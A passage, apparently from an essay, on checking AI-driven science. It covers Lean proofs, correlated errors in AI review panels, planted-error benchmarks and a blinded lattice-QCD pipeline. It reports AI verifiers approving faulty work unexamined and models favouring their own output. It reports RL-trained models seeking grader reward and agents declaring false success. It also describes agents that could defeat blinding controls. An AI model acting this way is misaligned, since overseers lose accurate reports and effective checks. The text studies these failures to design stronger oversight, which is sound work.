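The linear equations are a good candidate because the solver does not have to be trustworthy. For staggered quarks, multiplying a vector by the matrix never makes it shorter than m times its original length, where m is the quark mass in lattice units. The error in a solution is therefore at most the residual divided by m. If m is 0.001 and the residual is 10⁻¹⁰, the error cannot exceed 10⁻⁷. A program could establish this with a single multiplication by the matrix if it also tracked rounding errors. Eigner and colleagues also separate solving from checking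 for certain inequalities between matrices. An ordinary solver proposes an approximate answer, their system rounds it to exact fractions, and Lean checks those fractions.

A theorem about the sampling rule would apply only to the rule as mathematicians write it. Somebody would have to prove separately that the program on the supercomputer follows the rule.

For the extrapolation, Lean could certify only a conditional result. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) built a system for such results, described in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*. An AI agent proposes the assumptions, a scientist approves or rejects them, and Lean checks that the conclusion follows. They tested it with two agents on four small problems, such as predicting how long a cup of coffee takes to cool, and both agents solved all four. The scientist had to read 16 to 97 lines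 for each solution, while the full proofs had 115 to 428 lines.

A machine-checked result can still be wrong if one of its assumptions is wrong. In the earlier example of a continuum extrapolation, a straight line through two points gave 98.83 when the true answer was 100. Lean would certify 98.83, because that value follows from the data if the error is assumed to be exactly proportional to a².

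Writing out the assumptions could nevertheless expose gaps in an error budget. A formal proof deriving the mass of the Ω baryon from simulation data would need an explicit assumption about which other states contribute. BMW's fits relied on an unstated assumption of this kind. A formal version would have made it visible to every reader, but a physicist would still have been needed to question it.

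## Using AI to check AI in a research pipeline

A second AI model can question an assumption, which a proof assistant cannot do, and it can review a whole paper for a few dollars at most. Many developers therefore have one model check another's work and take agreement as a sign that the work is right. Agreement between AI models, like agreement between lattice groups, is strong evidence only when they are unlikely to make the same mistake.

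Suppose that five checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, the probability that all five miss a given error is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If half of each checker's misses are common to all five, at least 5 per cent of errors get past the whole panel, which is 5,000 times as many. The four extra checkers then at most halve the miss rate of a single checker, and adding more that share the same misses would not bring it below 5 per cent.

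### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both get wrong. Among 71 models, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. Among 349 models on another set of questions, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent from guessing. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did accurate models from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

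Shared mistakes distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the grader gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own, so weaker models looked better than they were. Models more accurate than the grader looked worse than they were, because it marked them down for correct answers that it had wrong.

A panel suffers in the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example whether one sentence followed from the other. An error meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

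n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent judges. Kohli measured φ = 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. These models are now old, and people often disagree about such sentences too, so the correlation for errors in physics could be quite different.

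For two checkers there is an exact formula, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use to separate accuracy from independence. If the checkers miss errors at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss an error with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The experiment tested 15 models on true and false statements, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity as well as from its written answer. With one way of reading the internal activity, the correlation ρ averaged 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of false statements, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 4.2 per cent for the same family and 3.3 per cent for different families. Keeping the same family but reducing each miss rate from 10 to 8 per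 cent would also give 3.3 per cent, so a small improvement in the checkers can help as much as using a model from a different developer. In the experiment, mixing families lowered the share of false statements that both models accepted only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another way of reading the activity the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without an answer key, much as lattice theorists check calculations against exact identities. They gave the models pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. This method exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in written answers. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

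With three or more checkers, knowing how often each pair misses the same error is not enough to work out how often all of them do. Suppose that there are 1,000 errors, that each of three checkers misses 100, and that each pair has 10 misses in common. Every pair then looks exactly independent. But all three checkers could miss the same 10 errors, or each pair could share a different 10, so that no error gets past all three. Someone has to count the joint failures directly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) did so and found that every model failed on the same 5.2 per cent of one set of mathematics problems. On a set of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of the 52 models got each question right. The science questions were multiple-choice, however, so a lucky guess by one model could hide a shared failure.

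When models make the same error, it tends to have a common cause, since slips in arithmetic would produce different answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which argues for using agreement between models as a check, examined the six of 198 science questions on which its whole panel gave the same wrong answer. It set two aside and traced the other four to a shared convention or rule of thumb. In one, every model reported the heat of a reaction per mole.

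### AI reviewers and planted errors

Other experiments found much less overlap in errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of other agents' work. On average, 16 per cent of their errors overlapped in research tasks and 21 per cent in programming tasks. In the programming tasks, GPT-5.4 was often too strict, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

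*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed test on scientific papers. The team had an AI model insert 357 errors of four types, from subtle to blatant, into 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. For example, a number might be wrong only in the second decimal, or a set of percentages might add up to more than 100. Each reviewer also received a clean copy of every paper, to measure false alarms. Three AI models decided whether a review had caught each error, and a person checked their decisions for one paper.

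The table shows the percentage of errors in the astrophysics papers that some of the systems found. The last column gives the share of each system's objections to clean copies that were clearly false. Skepthical, the team's own system, makes separate programs retrieve cited papers, recompute numbers and test equations. Claude Code is an agent that can run programs and fetch papers but doesn't have to.

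| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4 | 13 | 2 | 27 | 12 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 22 | 80 | 74 | 67 | 60 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18 | 80 | 76 | 73 | 61 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 21 | 79 | 55 | 58 | 53 | 5.2 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, long prompt | 27 | 91 | 71 | 56 | 61 | 3.5 |
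| Skepthical | 47 | 80 | 74 | 82 | 71 | 2.8 |

Running programs helped check numbers and mathematics, but only when the instructions were detailed. With a one-sentence prompt, Claude Code wrote no scripts and found 29 per cent of the errors. Even with the long prompt, it never fetched a cited paper. Skepthical was required to fetch cited papers, which explains why it did better at checking citations. That advantage disappeared in the machine-learning papers, probably because the models already knew that literature well.

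The comparison between Skepthical and Claude Code is the best evidence that AI checkers can be nearly independent. They relied on different methods, and the correlation between their misses was about 0.04 for both citations and numbers. With that correlation, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 2 per cent for errors in numbers, or about one of the 45 that the team planted. Near-independence helps much less with citations, where the joint miss rate is 40 per cent because each system missed more than half of the errors.

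Both systems used models that developers have since replaced, so the detection rates are probably out of date. The effect of the checking method is likely to last longer. Two AI checkers seem to gain more independence from checking a paper in different ways than from having different developers, much as two lattice groups gain independence by using different discretisations.

Scores were lower in tests that used different tasks. In *ProReviewer* (2026), researchers inserted one reasoning error into each of 115 papers, and the best AI reviewer found 27 per cent of the errors. That reviewer used a small model, and some of the errors counted as missed were in its notes but not in its final review.

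A planted error is a fair test only if someone could find it from the paper alone. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) notes that studies rarely establish this, and its own benchmark includes 145 errors that its makers had verified as detectable. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark that uses real errors instead of planted ones. Each error was either acknowledged by the paper's authors or led to a retraction. But a paper may contain other errors that nobody has recorded, so a reviewer that finds one appears to have raised a false alarm.

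### Favouring the work and satisfying the grader

An AI checker can also fail by barely examining the work. When AI verifiers in *TeamBench* (2026) gave a verdict on other agents' faulty submissions, they accepted 49 per cent of them. The figure is 22 per cent if a missing verdict counts as a rejection. Some approved the work without looking at the evidence, and others just repeated the worker's statement that the task was complete.

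Models may be especially poor judges of their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. Having a model write a program to check its work does not fully solve this problem. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that a model with a blind spot can leave a case out of its work and then write a checking program that does not look for that case, so the program runs correctly and reports success despite the omission.

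Another problem comes from how developers train AI models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader misses some kind of error, training can make that kind of error more common, whereas a bug in a lattice program does not change in response to the tests that miss it.

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether such training also creates a general tendency to aim for whatever the grader rewards. This is hard to measure because good work usually satisfies both graders and users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the example of teaching a model that its grader rewards a certain programming style. If the model adopts it, the model may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like the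 style too. The researchers therefore trained models on invented documents in which the grader rewarded one thing and the users or developers wanted another. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. The later versions more often did what the grader rewarded.

o3 is an old model, and released models do get safety training, so the experiment does not show how strong the tendency is in current agents. But it does show that reinforcement learning can strengthen it. An agent with this tendency might produce errors that its checkers are unusually likely to miss. A miss rate measured on honest mistakes would then be too low.

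Repeated attempts can cause similar trouble without any training. Suppose a checker passes a wrong result 10 per cent of the time, and an agent revises its work after each rejection but never corrects the error. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Verdicts on similar versions are usually correlated, which lowers this figure. For automatic answer checkers, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.53 between failures on eight answers to the same question.

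### A pipeline built on lattice practices

Nobody appears to have published a test of an AI research pipeline that combines the main lattice practices. The design below is an inference from how those practices have worked, except for steps credited to a source. Suppose, for example, that AI agents are computing a nucleon charge that no experiment has measured.

1. A physicist writes down exactly what the agents are to compute, including the normalisation, the quark masses, the length scale and the accuracy required. Nobody may change this text afterwards. Eigner and colleagues propose such a freeze, and they have every tool work from the frozen text and never from another tool's code, which could pass on a misreading.
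2. Two or more agents, built on models from different developers, write separate programs. One fits the excited states and the other uses the summation method. If there is enough computing time, they also use configurations with different discretisations.
3. A small fixed program multiplies each agent's correlations by secret factors.
4. Each agent also computes quantities with known answers. These include the axial charge, measured as 1.275, and the numbers of up and down quarks in the proton, whose ratio must be 2.
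5. A person plants errors in copies of the programs and the draft paper. AI checkers that took no part in the work review the altered and unaltered copies without knowing which is which.
6. The agents fix their methods. Only then does the physicist remove the factors, run each analysis once more and publish the results, whether or not they agree.

The secret factors need more care here than they did for RBC and UKQCD, who relied on their members' good faith. An agent with access to the stored configurations could recompute the true correlations. It should therefore develop its program on a small practice ensemble and submit it to a separate computer, which runs it on the real configurations and returns only the results multiplied by the secret factors. The axial charge and the new charge need different factors, because an agent could work out the axial charge's factor from its known value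 of 1.275. Within one quantity, the up-quark and down-quark parts should share a factor so that it cancels in their ratio and the exact test still works.

Hiding the axial charge also prevents an agent from adjusting its fits until it gets 1.275. If the result is 9 per cent too low after the factor is removed, the treatment of excited states has probably failed and the new charge is suspect too. A correct axial charge would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the same excited states can distort the two charges by different amounts.

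A mistake in the frozen text would affect every agent. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a real case from a catalogue of satellites. Two programs, written in different languages with different data structures, agreed on seven published counts. Three of the counts were wrong, one by more than a factor of four, because both programs imported the same list of status codes, which was based on a misreading of the catalogue. The first correction misread two more codes, and somebody noticed these errors only after going through the catalogue's definitions line by line. The paper recommends listing every definition the two programs share and checking each one against the original source. For the nucleon charge, the list would include the normalisation and the length scale.

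Planted errors give a rough measure of how well the checking works. If the checkers find 18 of 20, the observed miss rate is 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 per cent. If the true rate were 32 per cent, the checkers would miss two or fewer of the 20 about once in 40 trials, and if it were 1.2 per cent, they would miss two or more about as rarely. Even if they found all 20, the miss rate could be as high as 17 per cent. If they found 180 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 6 and 15 per cent.

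The difference changes the estimate of how many errors remain in the real work. Suppose the same checkers also find nine genuine errors. If they miss 1 per cent of errors, they have probably found them all. If they miss 10 per cent, about one more probably remains, and if they miss 32 per cent, about four probably remain.

These estimates assume that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, but planted errors may well be easier. In the astrophysics papers of Zubeldia and colleagues, the main systems together found 24 per cent of the blatant citation errors but only 9 per cent of the subtle ones, so the result depends heavily on the mixture of blatant and subtle errors. People can also plant only the kinds of mistake they have thought of. Before BMW's paper went to review, nobody in the collaboration would have planted the contamination of the Ω mass, because it had not occurred to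 them. If the checkers miss a third of the planted errors, they probably miss at least a third of the real ones, so planted errors are useful for estimating a lower limit on the share missed.

The pipeline should also keep a complete record, including random seeds and the number of times each agent submitted its work to a checker. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 automated research systems and found that 83 per cent had released their code, but only 38 per cent had released the seeds or logs that an outsider would need to reproduce a run. At least one checker should stay out of the revision process and see only the final version, so that the agents cannot adapt their work to its verdicts.

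### How much to leave to people

Eigner and colleagues would keep a person in charge at four fixed points, because some questions of fidelity can't be answered until somebody says what they meant. Before the run, the person states the claims and the conditions for accepting them. After the tools finish, the person reviews how the system interpreted any ambiguous wording. An audit then compares what the tools checked with what the author claimed, and the person decides what to do about each mismatch. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts.

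The four decisions require the author to say what the claim means, and on that question the author has an advantage over any outside reviewer, human or AI. They do not require anyone to search a long paper for flaws, which people, like AI, do unreliably. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. Human reviewers are also scarce. According to *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, one conference in 2026 received 19,814 papers, which required about 80,000 reviews.

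The proposal's main weakness is that if the same misreading affects every tool, there is no mismatch for anyone to decide on. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their system a single AI model wrote the input for every tool. They suggest repeating a sample of the audits with a different model or a person. They have not yet measured how many mismatches their method finds or how much time it takes.

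Yang takes the opposite view, that software can do all of the classical mathematical validation. Most people who run simulations lack the training in numerical analysis to do these checks themselves, and a program runs them even when time is short. The Judge Agent helped most on the hardest problems. On 24 research-level problems from outside scientists, it raised the success rate from 29 to 79 per cent.

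The best reply to Yang is that the guarantees depend on a specification written by a language model and cover only problems for which a program can calculate a firm limit on the error. A program can't do this for a complete lattice calculation, but it can for parts of one, such as the linear equations, which a person has little reason to check by hand. Yang's approach is therefore compatible with the fixed decision points, since software can check the solution and a person can check the specification, which is usually much shorter.

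In the four small problems that Medvedev and colleagues worked on, the scientist reviewed the assumptions and conclusions between one and six times before accepting them, while Lean checked up to 43 versions of a proof. Their method requires scientists who can read Lean.

Other researchers doubt that AI is ready to make the open-ended decisions in research, such as what to investigate and when a result is convincing. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI agents attempt four machine-learning papers, and three failed. When a planned method proved slow or difficult, the agents replaced it with a simpler one, and they sometimes declared success despite obvious failures. The fourth paper was accepted by a conference for work with AI first authors. One of its three AI reviewers gave it the top mark and found no significant weakness. The human reviewer gave it a lower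 mark and pointed out that the paper had not tested stronger methods for comparison.

The agents in that study used models from 2025, and progress since then has been fast, so Epoch AI's own work is a better guide to the present. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in February 2026 AI failed every task that one of Epoch's researchers tried to hand over. By October the best models averaged 65 per cent against the standard Epoch expects of its staff. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82 per cent, but none of the six models tested that month met the full standard on any task. In research tasks they tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and struggle to pick out the main findings.

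Those weaknesses matter a great deal for checking. A reader found BMW's problem with the Ω mass because they recognised it from another calculation. An AI reviewer might do the same, since models are trained on far more papers than any physicist has read. Researchers could test this by giving a model the first versions of papers that were later found to have serious flaws, provided that the corrections appeared after its training. Until someone has done this with lattice papers, it would be unwise to rely on AI alone to identify what an error budget has left out.

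Cost is a strong argument for using AI checkers in addition to people. Zubeldia and colleagues paid between $0.34 and $2.41 for each AI review of an astrophysics paper. At the higher price, reviewing all 722 of OpenAI's October manuscripts would cost about $1,740. Having people assess the resulting objections would cost far more. Skepthical, the most expensive system, raised about seven objections per clean paper. If a mathematician needed 20 minutes to assess each one, the 722 manuscripts would take about 1,700 hours. The true figure could be higher, because objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Across the main systems, 30 per cent of the mathematical objections to the astrophysics papers and 67 per cent of those to the machine-learning papers were false.

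In lattice QCD, AI could make independent programs and analyses much cheaper. RBC and UKQCD needed five groups of physicists for their blind analysis, and a collaboration could now cheaply add several groups of AI agents. AI would save little on new configurations, which still need months of supercomputer time. If cheap analyses led groups to rely on one set of configurations, the additional agreement between results would not protect against a fault in the sampling.
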